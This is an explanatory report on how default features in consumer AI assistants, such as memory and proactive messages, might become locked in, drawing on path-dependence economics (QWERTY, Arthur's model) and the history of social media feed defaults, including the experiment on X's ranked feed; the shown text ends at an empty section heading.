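# Lock-in of default interaction features in consumer AI assistants

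## What are the interaction defaults of AI assistants?

A consumer AI assistant is an app or website that uses a language model (a program that learned to write from very large amounts of text) to answer requests typed or spoken in ordinary language. People use these assistants to draft emails, plan trips, revise for exams and talk over their problems. The main ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. Companion apps such as Replika run on similar models but offer companionship through a lasting character who plays a friend or partner.

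A default in an AI assistant is the setting that applies when a user makes no choice. An interaction default governs how the assistant deals with its user, such as whether it remembers past conversations, messages the user first or keeps one persona. Many other defaults, such as the color of the screen, are trivial.

A default is what a user gets without changing any settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude on personal plans saves notes on a user's job, projects and acquaintances by default. It can also save notes on the user's health, religion or politics, but only after the user turns that on.

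*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) distinguishes a feature, such as a button, from its affordance, the action the button suggests to the user. It also uses a scale from the theorist Jenny Davis, on which a technology can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. A switch that is off by default allows a feature, while one that is on by default comes close to encouraging it, since a user who does nothing will use it.

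An option can also be available but hard to find. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 2023 study of ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chats out of model training. They had to either give up their chat history or find a request procedure in an FAQ page, and no participant found the procedure. OpenAI now has a switch for this in its data controls.

### The four defaults

Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who mentions once that she is vegetarian and, weeks later, gets meatless dishes when she asks for meal ideas. ChatGPT's memory at first depended largely on cues such as "remember that", but it now updates in the background. Persistent memory can also produce unwelcome results. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*,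 Grush (2026) recalls pretending to invest with a chatbot for fun. Almost six months later, he asked a related question about real investments, and the chatbot told him how much his imaginary stock had gained.

A proactive message is a message or notification that the assistant sends when the user has not asked for one at that moment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes such a feature for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. ChatGPT did research overnight, drawing on the user's past chats, and presented a set of short visual summaries in the morning. A user who had once asked about an urban garden might get advice on tomato varieties. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and pointed users to scheduled tasks, which can produce much the same briefing, but only once a user asks for it. OpenAI's newer dots, agents that keep working between conversations, can text users unprompted, but only after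 the user has created one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on phone notifications from social software that classes persistent prompts of this sort as nagging, because they push people into "social situations" with a machine.

Persona continuity means that an assistant keeps the same manner and apparent character over time and across model versions. Users accustomed to brisk, dry answers notice when the same app turns chatty. In ChatGPT, OpenAI usually initiates such changes. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record a May 2026 update that gave the most-used model a different style, with fewer long and bullet-heavy replies. In June the company retired the GPT-5.2 models and moved existing conversations to their GPT-5.5 counterparts. Users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, but these settings change the current model's manner and do not bring back an old model. Customers come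 to companion apps for a lasting character, so continuity there is closer to the product itself than to a setting.

A streak is a displayed count of consecutive days of use that resets when the user misses a day. The language-learning app Duolingo made streaks familiar. OpenAI has added some study tools also found in such apps to ChatGPT, including interactive quizzes in August 2026 and flashcards in September, but did not mention a streak for either in its release notes.

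### Settings in late 2026

Companies publish more about memory than about any other default, but it can still be hard to establish whether memory starts on or off. Anthropic states this explicitly. Google did too in August 2025, when its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini would draw on past chats unless the user turned this off. The feature began with paying subscribers, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that it was reaching free users worldwide except in Europe, where it would arrive later.

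OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the memory controls but not their default settings. Popular Science says ChatGPT's memory is on by default. BGR reported the same in June 2025 for every market except the EU, where memory was off by default. OpenAI has since replaced the memory system, so the EU exception may no longer apply.

Meta says that Meta AI may automatically save relevant details from a chat and notify the user that its memory has changed, though users may have to ask it to save details on certain topics. Meta does not state a default setting for memory, but automatic saving means it is effectively on for a user who does nothing. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) shows that the feature began in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, so many people encountered it in a messaging app they already used.

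Microsoft, which released a new Copilot app in August 2026, gives users separate switches for saved memories, sharing data with other Microsoft products, and personalized ads. Its instructions explain how to turn each one off but not whether it is on by default. BGR's *You Should Disable This Invasive New Microsoft Feature Right Now* found that the switch for sharing data from other products was already on and that users had not been notified.

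Google asks users before turning on its most intrusive option, Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini read their Gmail, photos, search history and YouTube history. A card lets them connect all the apps, some of them, or none. If they agree, Personal Intelligence is on by default in each new chat, and they have to turn it off chat by chat or disconnect the apps.

| Assistant | Setting | Starting position | Where age, region or plan changes it | Source |
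|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory | On | Off in the EU as of June 2025; parents can manage it for linked teen accounts; newer version off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | BGR, OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | Scheduled tasks, including daily briefings | Off until the user sets one up | Free users: at most three active tasks, each running no more than once a day | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | Warmth, enthusiasm, emoji | OpenAI's own style until the user adjusts it | | OpenAI |
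| Gemini | Use of past chats | On | Free users in Europe did not yet have it in February 2026 | Google, 9to5Google |
| Gemini | Personal Intelligence | User is asked, then on in every new chat | Adults in the US on a paid plan, as of March 2026 | Google |
| Claude | Memory | On | Off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner allows it | Anthropic |
| Claude | Sensitive topics in memory | Off; a one-time notice offers it | Organizations must also allow it | Anthropic |
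| Claude | Search of past chats | On | Paid plans only | Anthropic |
| Meta AI | Saving details from chats | Happens automatically | Not available in all areas | Meta |
| Copilot | Saved memories | Switch provided; Microsoft does not give its starting position | | Microsoft |
| Copilot | Data from other Microsoft products | On | | BGR |
| Copilot | Personalized ads | Switch provided; Microsoft does not give its starting position | Never for under-18s; ads appear only to people without Microsoft 365 | Microsoft |

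Memory is usually on by default for individuals, while organizations more often have to opt in. Anthropic, for example, turns memory on by default on its Free plan but leaves it off on its Enterprise plan until an owner enables it. A plausible reason is that business customers have administrators and legal departments who object to surprises. An exception is ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, which was off when introduced to Enterprise customers but was to turn on automatically after a two-week preview unless an administrator opted out.

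Companies also use existing user behavior to choose defaults. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default permission for new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature, which can read medical records and fitness data. Users who had not changed their general plugin settings would now get "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use the data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. That is a fair argument for the default, but up to 30% had chosen a more cautious setting, and new users who want one now have to find it themselves.

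### Users and revenue

These defaults reach a very large number of people. OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). PPC Land reported more than 1 billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app in "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says" (October 2026). These figures do not show which product people use more, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once in the month. If a tenth of OpenAI's weekly users never changed the memory setting, the default would determine whether memory is on for about 120 million people.

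Whether a company gains when users come back more often depends on how it earns its money. With a flat monthly subscription, a customer who opens the app ten times a day pays the same as one who opens it twice, and costs more to serve. The company gains only indirectly, if frequent users are less likely to cancel or if they reach a usage limit and buy a bigger plan. OpenAI's Pro plans run from $100 to $500 a month, with higher limits at each step.

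A company that earns money from ads has less reason to limit chats, because each extra conversation is another place to show an ad. OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, but not on its higher plans. It extended the ads to the UK in June 2026, and in August it announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go. OpenAI did not link the two decisions, and cheaper models may explain the unlimited chats just as well.

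Ads also raise the value of memory. In Copilot, Microsoft's generic ads depend on the most recent content of the current conversation, while its personalized ads may use chat history and saved memories. A Copilot user who leaves memory and ad personalization on therefore supplies data for both better answers and better-targeted ads. At Meta, information also flows the other way, because the company personalizes Meta AI's replies using interests it infers from people's activity on its apps, including the ads they look at.

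Commerce is a third possible source of income. In 2026 OpenAI added to ChatGPT restaurant reservations, job listings and a virtual fitting room. Any merchant fees would reward OpenAI for getting people to shop through ChatGPT, and an assistant that knows a user's size and budget has an advantage in doing that.

When OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, it wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" (MacRumors, *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, 2025). Ten months later it was bringing ads to British users. A company can sell ads and still suggest breaks, but OpenAI's revenue now depends more directly on frequent use than it would with subscriptions alone.

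For now, these defaults are still easy to change. A user can reach ChatGPT's memory switch in a few taps. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it disconnected the Gmail and photo links that some Gemini users had already made and asked them to choose again. OpenAI withdrew Pulse, its daily briefing, from paying customers with two weeks' notice. But Pulse only ever reached the Pro plan, and withdrawing it from a small group of subscribers is a much smaller step than switching off memory for hundreds of millions of people who have spent years telling an assistant about their lives. It is unclear which of these settings will still be easy to change in five years, and whether the user, the company or a regulator would be able to change them.

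## What does it mean for a design to be locked in, and how could one tell?

Economists use two terms to discuss how a setting that is easy to change now may be hard to change in five years. Path dependence is a process in which early, possibly accidental events strongly influence which outcome lasts. Lock-in is a state in which an outcome persists because leaving it would take more money or effort than any one party will spend, even if people would prefer another outcome. Either can occur without the other. A company might turn memory on by default because one manager liked it, then drop the setting a year later without trouble. Another might choose the same default after careful study and later be unable to drop it.

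### The typewriter keyboard

Both terms owe much of their fame to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985). David asked why computers still had a keyboard layout that their engineering did not require, and traced it to a fault in Christopher Sholes's typewriter of 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and because they hit the paper from below, she could not see the damage until she lifted the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

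QWERTY was barely established in 1880, when, by David's estimate, there were about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold machines without typebars, which avoided the problem of typebars jamming. Some of these had a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars started offering QWERTY as well.

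David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. A typewriter was now more useful to an office that could easily hire people trained on it, a condition David called technical interrelatedness. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines cheaper to use, so the system as a whole had economies of scale. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change a layout at little cost, while typists could not easily unlearn one.

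David compared this to drawing colored balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. Each draw makes that color more likely to come up next time, so the first few draws matter most. He did not claim to know how much of the economy works this way.

### Arthur's model, step by step

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), published in revised form in 1989, models such contests mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. An observer does not know the order of arrival, so to the observer each new arrival is equally likely to be R or S.

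An R-type who chooses A receives a_R + r·n_A, and one who chooses B receives b_R + r·n_B. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, a_R is larger than b_R because R-types prefer A, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. An R-type gives up A when b_R + r·n_B exceeds a_R + r·n_A, which means when

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r.

In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives figures adapted from the 1989 version, with a_R = 10, b_R = 8 and r = 0.1. The right-hand side is then (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20, so an R-type chooses B instead of A once B leads by more than 20.

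| Already chose A | Already chose B | R-type's payoff from A | R-type's payoff from B | R-type takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 30 | 40 | 13 | 12 | A |
| 30 | 50 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 30 | 60 | 13 | 14 | B |

R-types choose A and S-types choose B until one option leads by more than 20. Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one toward A or toward B. Eventually the lead passes 20 in one direction. From then on, both types choose the leader, every choice adds to the lead, and nothing inside the model can reverse it.

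A random-walk model shows how much early adopters matter. Suppose that designs A and B start with equal chances and that people facing an exact tie take their favorite. Once A is ahead by seven, it has a two in three chance of taking the whole market, and a lead of about seven is ordinary after fifty coin tosses. The contest lasts about 440 adopters on average, and the tastes of everyone who comes later don't affect the result.

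A small subsidy for B stops working soon after. When A leads by 21, an S-type gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy of 1 for B would bring S-types back. When A leads by 100, the gain is 8, and the same subsidy would change nobody's choice.

All of this depends on r being positive. If r is zero, each type always chooses its favorite and the market shares approach one half each. If r is negative, as when popularity drives up the price of a scarce input, people drift toward whichever technology is behind. Arthur also described a case in which the benefits of adoption level off and both technologies can survive. His model assumes that nobody owns A or B, nobody uses both, and nobody switches after choosing, and these simplifications matter a good deal for software.

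### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes David's account of the typewriter and concludes that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout patented by August Dvorak and a colleague, in which retraining typists reportedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis had to search for a long time to find a copy of the Navy report, which was held by an organization devoted to the Dvorak keyboard.

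*Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason, described flaws in a Navy study of the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and went from 32 words a minute to 56, while 18 others who got further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the Navy's researchers compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak typists, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was then the Navy's top expert on such studies, and a later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

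Strong ran a better controlled test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten QWERTY typists retraining on Dvorak needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practiced on QWERTY. The agency decided in 1956 to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress 2023). Estimates of Dvorak's advantage today are modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2% to 6% at most, and the design researcher Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

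Their wider argument concerns what anyone may infer from a design that lasts. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a paper of 1995, sorted path dependence into three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life, and be no worse off.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
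- In the third degree, the choice is worse and a remedy is or was feasible, so that people could have reached the better outcome with what they knew.

Only the third degree is a market mistake in their sense. A layout that lasts a century could be an example of any of the three, so persistence alone does not show that anyone made a mistake.

They also doubted that the third degree happens often, because someone could profit from a known improvement. In Arthur's second example, A gives the first ten adopters 10 each, and each later group of ten gets 1 more per person than the group before. B starts at 4 and rises by 3. People who look only at their own payoff always choose A, yet a hundred adopters would receive 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B. If a company owned B, it could pay the first adopters to join and recover the money from later ones.

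Sony's early lead in home video did not last. The company launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS machines came in 1977 with longer recording times, and by mid-1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. Feedback sped up this change of leader, since, as Puffert notes, manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

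Laboratory evidence also supports the skeptics. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), ran market experiments in 2009 and found no example of participants staying with an inferior product. But participants in an experiment have not spent years learning a keyboard, so the result is better evidence about lock-in from chance early leads than about lock-in from skills and habits.

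### The replies

David answered that his critics had changed the subject. To him, path dependence describes a process, and a process can depend on history without producing a bad result. For example, it does not matter which side of the road a country drives on. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

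David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, also argued that the third degree of path dependence is close to empty by definition, because if everyone would gain from a move even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have moved. It is therefore unsurprising to find few such cases. In his usage, a system is locked in when it has settled into a stable state that it will not leave without an outside shock, and that state may be excellent, middling or poor.

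Another reply is that an analyst who accepts today's situation as given, and asks only whether switching now would be worthwhile, leaves out the money people spent coping with an earlier choice. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, used the example of the millennium bug, the date fault in old software that cost about $300 billion to repair. Every repair was sensible once the old code was in place. He also argued that where feedback of Arthur's kind exists, theory gives no reason to presume that the market picked the best option, so those who believe it did should have to show it.

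Puffert accepts that retraining would not be worth its cost, so staying with QWERTY is not a market failure. He also says that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's main mechanism, the typing schools and manuals that taught touch typing only on QWERTY. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations to test some of the disputed stories about the layout and found that the results supported David. QWERTY may well have become the standard by accident, and keeping it may still be sensible.

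### Users, companies and whole industries

"Locked in" can describe a person, a company or an industry, and the causes differ.

User-level lock-in means that a person keeps a setting or a product because switching would mean losing something they have learned or stored, such as a typist's trained finger movements. The effort of switching can also be spread over time. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes a man who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard with him but gave up because he would have had to install drivers on each Windows machine he used. He could have managed a single switch, but this small task would have recurred with every new computer.

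Firm-level lock-in means that a company cannot withdraw a feature. Customers may rely on it, revenue may depend on it, or the company's own organization may be built around it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the information channels and codes inside organizations to long-lived machinery, which people are reluctant to replace. If an assistant's advertising system, quality measures and staff's work all depend on memory being on, turning it off means reworking all three.

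Industry-level lock-in means that all products converge on one convention because each maker follows what it thinks buyers and rivals will treat as normal. The typewriter makers who added QWERTY around 1900 were not locked in as companies, since they could change a keyboard cheaply, but they adopted it to match everybody else. Railway networks, by contrast, can each be locked in without converging on one standard. Australia and Argentina each have three regional track gauges and no common one, because every network has been slow to leave its own.

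William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in manufacturing in the 1970s, described how an industry's designs converge. In a young industry, makers try very different designs because neither they nor their customers know what the product should be. Then buyers come to expect one combination of features, which Abernathy and Utterback called the dominant design. Competition shifts to cost and reliability, companies buy specialized equipment and train specialized staff, and radical change becomes expensive. The box where people type a message to an assistant, with the reply below it, may already be a dominant design. It is less clear whether memory that is on by default will become part of it.

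David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that they could later reverse cheaply, because their decisions would often be wrong.

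### Which sources of feedback does an assistant default have?

Arthur's r can come from several sources. The most powerful is the direct network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's contest with Myspace as an example of a winner that pulls further ahead. An assistant's default has almost no network effect. A user's memory setting is worth the same to her whether ten people or a billion have theirs on. On social media she may put up with a feed design shared across platforms, such as ranked posts or infinite scroll, because leaving would mean leaving her friends. If she dislikes how an assistant behaves, she can move to another without persuading anybody to come with her.

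Assistants improve with use. Arthur treated this effect, learning by using, as a common source of increasing returns. Companies see which options people use and focus their work on those. OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's Health permissions resembles David's urn because earlier users' choices set the default for later users.

Interrelatedness is also growing. In Copilot, personalized ads can draw on saved memories, so ending saved memories would also affect the ads. This dependence creates lock-in mainly for the company. Skill, which kept typists from switching, seems to be a weaker source of lock-in here, because a request in plain English works in any assistant.

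The closest match to Arthur's r may be within a single account, where one person's earlier conversations play the role of earlier adopters. If an assistant remembers, each conversation can make the next one more useful, so someone who started with ChatGPT by chance gains more reason to stay. With the numbers from the worked example, a person who prefers Claude's manner by 2 points would still choose ChatGPT once it was more than 20 remembered conversations ahead. Because people start with different assistants, the result would be many locked-in users and a divided market.

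That prediction is weaker for assistants because they may not meet two of Arthur's conditions. The benefit of memory may level off, since an assistant learns little from the tenth mention that a user is vegetarian. Many people also use several assistants (multi-homing), while the model assumes each person chooses once. Nobody can determine from theory how large r is for memory or how long the benefit keeps growing, so evidence on what people lose by leaving matters more here than the model does.

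### Three tests

One test is whether the design persists after its original cause has gone, which economists call hysteresis. QWERTY outlived the jamming typebars of early typewriters. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, came from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and trains now run on it at 300 kilometers an hour. A default reply style would pass this test if a company designed it around the quirks of one model and kept it long after retiring that model. But a new reason for keeping a design can replace the old one. Digitopoly suggests that QWERTY may be close to optimal again on phones, where software guesses which tiny key the user meant to hit. Applying the test to an assistant also requires knowing why the company chose the default, which companies seldom explain in full.

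A second test is whether users prefer an alternative that is actually available, since claims about hypothetical alternatives can't be tested. For example, some writers hold that electric cars would have beaten gasoline ones if engineers had worked on them since 1900. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can refute this, since nobody knows what those engineers would have learned. Figures on how many people keep a default are weak evidence too. Anyone with a computer can switch to the Dvorak keyboard layout almost for free, and Liebowitz and Margolis count it against Dvorak that few people do. But some people may simply not want to install drivers. Similarly, a person who leaves an assistant's memory on may like it or may never have seen the switch. Better evidence would come from letting people choose with both options in front of them and nothing preselected, as Google does before it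 connects Gemini to a user's Gmail and photos, and comparing their choices with those of people who got the setting automatically. A wide gap would mean that the preset explains the numbers more than preference does.

The remaining test is what reversal has cost when somebody tried it. Britain's railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Scott that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and yielded a social return of about 24% a year. The railways still did not switch, because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or compensate the owners, and the savings would come only once most of the old wagons had gone. After the government nationalized both railways and collieries, the small wagons soon began to disappear. The obstacle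 had been the division of ownership and costs. Elsewhere the obstacle is physical, as in Spain, where an estimated cost of $5 billion has kept the railways from converting to the standard gauge.

An assistant company controls its defaults and can change them for every user with a software update, so it faces neither obstacle. But users could lose something they value, and the company could lose revenue that depends on the old setting. OpenAI's withdrawal of Pulse affected too few people to show how large either loss would be.

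## How did social media feed conventions become entrenched?

Social media feeds are the closest precedent for the defaults of AI assistants. Social media companies can change a design for every user overnight, and users, researchers and some former employees have pressed them to do so. Some feed conventions, the designs that platforms share, have survived two decades of complaints, while others proved fairly easy to drop.

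### Where the conventions came from

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles one at a time to see what they were doing. Several hundred thousand people joined a protest group within days, partly because News Feed showed users when their friends joined. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologized, added privacy controls and kept the feed. David Kirkpatrick's history of the company, *The Facebook Effect* (2010), puts page views at 12 billion in August 2006 and 22 billion in October. Some of that growth came from opening the site to the general public in late September, but it gave Facebook no reason to remove the feed. Twitter, which began the same year, and Instagram, which began in 2010, had a feed as their main screen from the start.

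Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of a page. Aza Raskin, the designer usually credited with it, built it in 2006 to spare people a click and has since said he regrets it. Twitter, Facebook and Pinterest had all adopted it by the early 2010s. It suits companies that measure how long each visit lasts, because it removes natural stopping points. It did worse at companies that measured other outcomes. The craft marketplace Etsy tested it on search results around 2012 and dropped it after finding that shoppers clicked on fewer items and bought fewer from search. Google added continuous scrolling to its search results in 2021 and removed it in 2024, saying that it had not made people much more satisfied.

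Facebook added the Like button in February 2009. The video site Vimeo already had one, and so did FriendFeed, a small network that Facebook bought later that year. Some Facebook employees feared that people would click Like instead of writing comments, but in a test, posts with the button drew more comments. YouTube replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs in 2010, and Twitter swapped its star for a heart in 2015. The button gave each company an easy way to tell what a person enjoyed. Once the companies relied on those clicks to rank posts, removing the button would have made the ranking worse.

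Platforms introduced ranking in stages. Facebook sorted News Feed by estimated interest early on, and in 2009 it made popular posts, rather than the newest ones, the default view. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, its early algorithm aimed to increase clicks, likes, comments and total time spent. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* describes how Twitter began in 2015 to show people posts they had missed and introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016. Instagram also switched to ranking in 2016, explaining that people missed about 70% of the posts in their feeds.

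TikTok's For You feed then removed the need to follow anyone by recommending popular videos from the whole platform. In the competition-policy site ProMarket, Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy group, say TikTok's growth since 2020 led YouTube and Instagram to build similar feeds. They say TikTok ranks videos to increase time spent in the app and continued use over time.

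Autoplay spread within about three years. Netflix began playing the next episode automatically in 2012. Facebook started playing videos in its feed without a click in 2013, and Twitter did the same in 2015. YouTube also began playing a next video by default in 2015. Facebook counted a view after three seconds, so a video that started by itself while a user scrolled slowly past could count. YouTube had switched from rewarding clicks to rewarding watch time in 2012, and it set a target of a billion hours a day.

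Push notifications depended on the companies behind phone operating systems. Apple let other companies' apps send them to iPhones in 2009 but required each app to ask permission first. Google followed on Android in 2010, and Android apps could send notifications by default until 2022, when Android 13 made newly installed apps ask. Notifications bring people back to an app several times a day, and Snapchat's streaks later gave users another reason to return. Because Google controlled the operating system, it could reverse the default for thousands of companies at once, and no single app had to give up its notifications while its rivals kept theirs.

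### The measures that rewarded them

Feed companies mostly tune their rankings to session length, return visits per day and engagement, which means anything a person does with a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, these measure the attention that companies sell to advertisers. X's ranking predicts likes, reposts and replies, while Facebook's and Instagram's predict different actions for different formats.

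Staff incentives also favor engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that companies often tie employees' performance targets to it, and sometimes their bonuses and promotions too. Teams choose between designs with A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. A platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but few platforms run long-term holdouts, which withhold a change from some users for twelve months or more to measure its effects over time.

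Short tests can reject a good design. If a team sends fewer annoying notifications, time spent in the app each day may dip at first and the team may drop the idea, even though over several months the change could leave people more satisfied and more likely to stay. A company that chooses designs by short tests will keep adding features that raise use within weeks. Companies that do this will tend to arrive at similar products, even if they don't try to copy each other.

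### Companies that tried to go back

Companies have often withdrawn new designs after complaints. In early 2018 Snapchat separated friends from celebrities and publishers, and more than a million people signed a petition against the redesign. The company moved friends' stories back that spring, but its daily users still fell from 191 million to 188 million in the second quarter. In March 2022 Twitter began showing its ranked timeline first, even to people who preferred the latest posts, and reversed the change within days.

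In July 2022, after complaints from many users, including Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, Instagram ended a test of a full-screen feed and temporarily cut back on recommended videos from strangers. But the same week, Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations made up about 15% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds and slightly more on Instagram, and that he expected those shares to more than double by the end of 2023.

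Restoring an old default has been much harder. Instagram brought back a chronological view in March 2022, six years after removing it, but only as a menu option. The ranked feed remained the default and came back whenever the user reopened the app. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended that choice in September 2026, when Australia was planning to let people opt out of ranking. He argued that in a chronological feed, brands and publishers drown out friends and "you spend a lot less time on the platform" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*).

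Schoon finds the last remark telling, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which wants feeds to change, partly supports Mosseri's other complaint. It accepts that chronological feeds can encourage spammy posting, expose people to more harmful content and lead some users to switch back.

Companies have been more willing to adjust ranking than to remove it. Facebook said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. It accepted the loss and kept ranking posts, giving more weight to exchanges between friends. Instagram tested hiding like counts in 2019 and in 2021 let each user decide, with counts visible by default. In June 2026 it extended a tool for choosing topics to the main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Only teenagers in the US can opt out of its algorithm altogether, under a legal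 settlement with state attorneys general (Bell, December 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram*).

### The experiment on X

Whether people could simply go back to a chronological feed depends partly on how ranking has already changed them. In 2023 X let each user choose between a chronological tab (Following) and a ranked tab (For you). This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

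Researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The study is in effect two experiments, one on people who began on the chronological feed and one on people who began on the ranked feed. Each compares people whom the researchers switched to the other feed with people who stayed on their original one. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

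| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people began on chronological) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people began on ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Priority for conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01, not significant |
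| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning on feed ranking raised engagement and moved several opinions to the right. For example, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points higher. Turning ranking off did not move opinions back.

Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed. Participants who had switched to the ranked feed were then more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of participants who had stayed on the chronological setting. Users keep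 following an account until they remove it, so the ranking still affects their feeds after they switch it off.

This would be hysteresis, but no participant had ranking switched on and then off. The researchers infer persistence by comparing two groups who were already using different feeds before the study began. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often college graduates and more frequent users of X. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not change the results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to new content.

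The evidence on follows also comes from a smaller group than the main sample. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. In that group, ranking raised the share following a conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents. Party loyalty, hostility to the other side and well-being did not change detectably. X's algorithm in the summer of 2023 may also have favored conservative posts more than other platforms' algorithms do.

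The study suggests that users depend only weakly on the ranked feed itself. A quarter of these active users had already left the default, and the others' engagement barely fell when the researchers moved them off it. The accounts they had started following while using the ranked feed were harder to give up, whether or not people liked ranking.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

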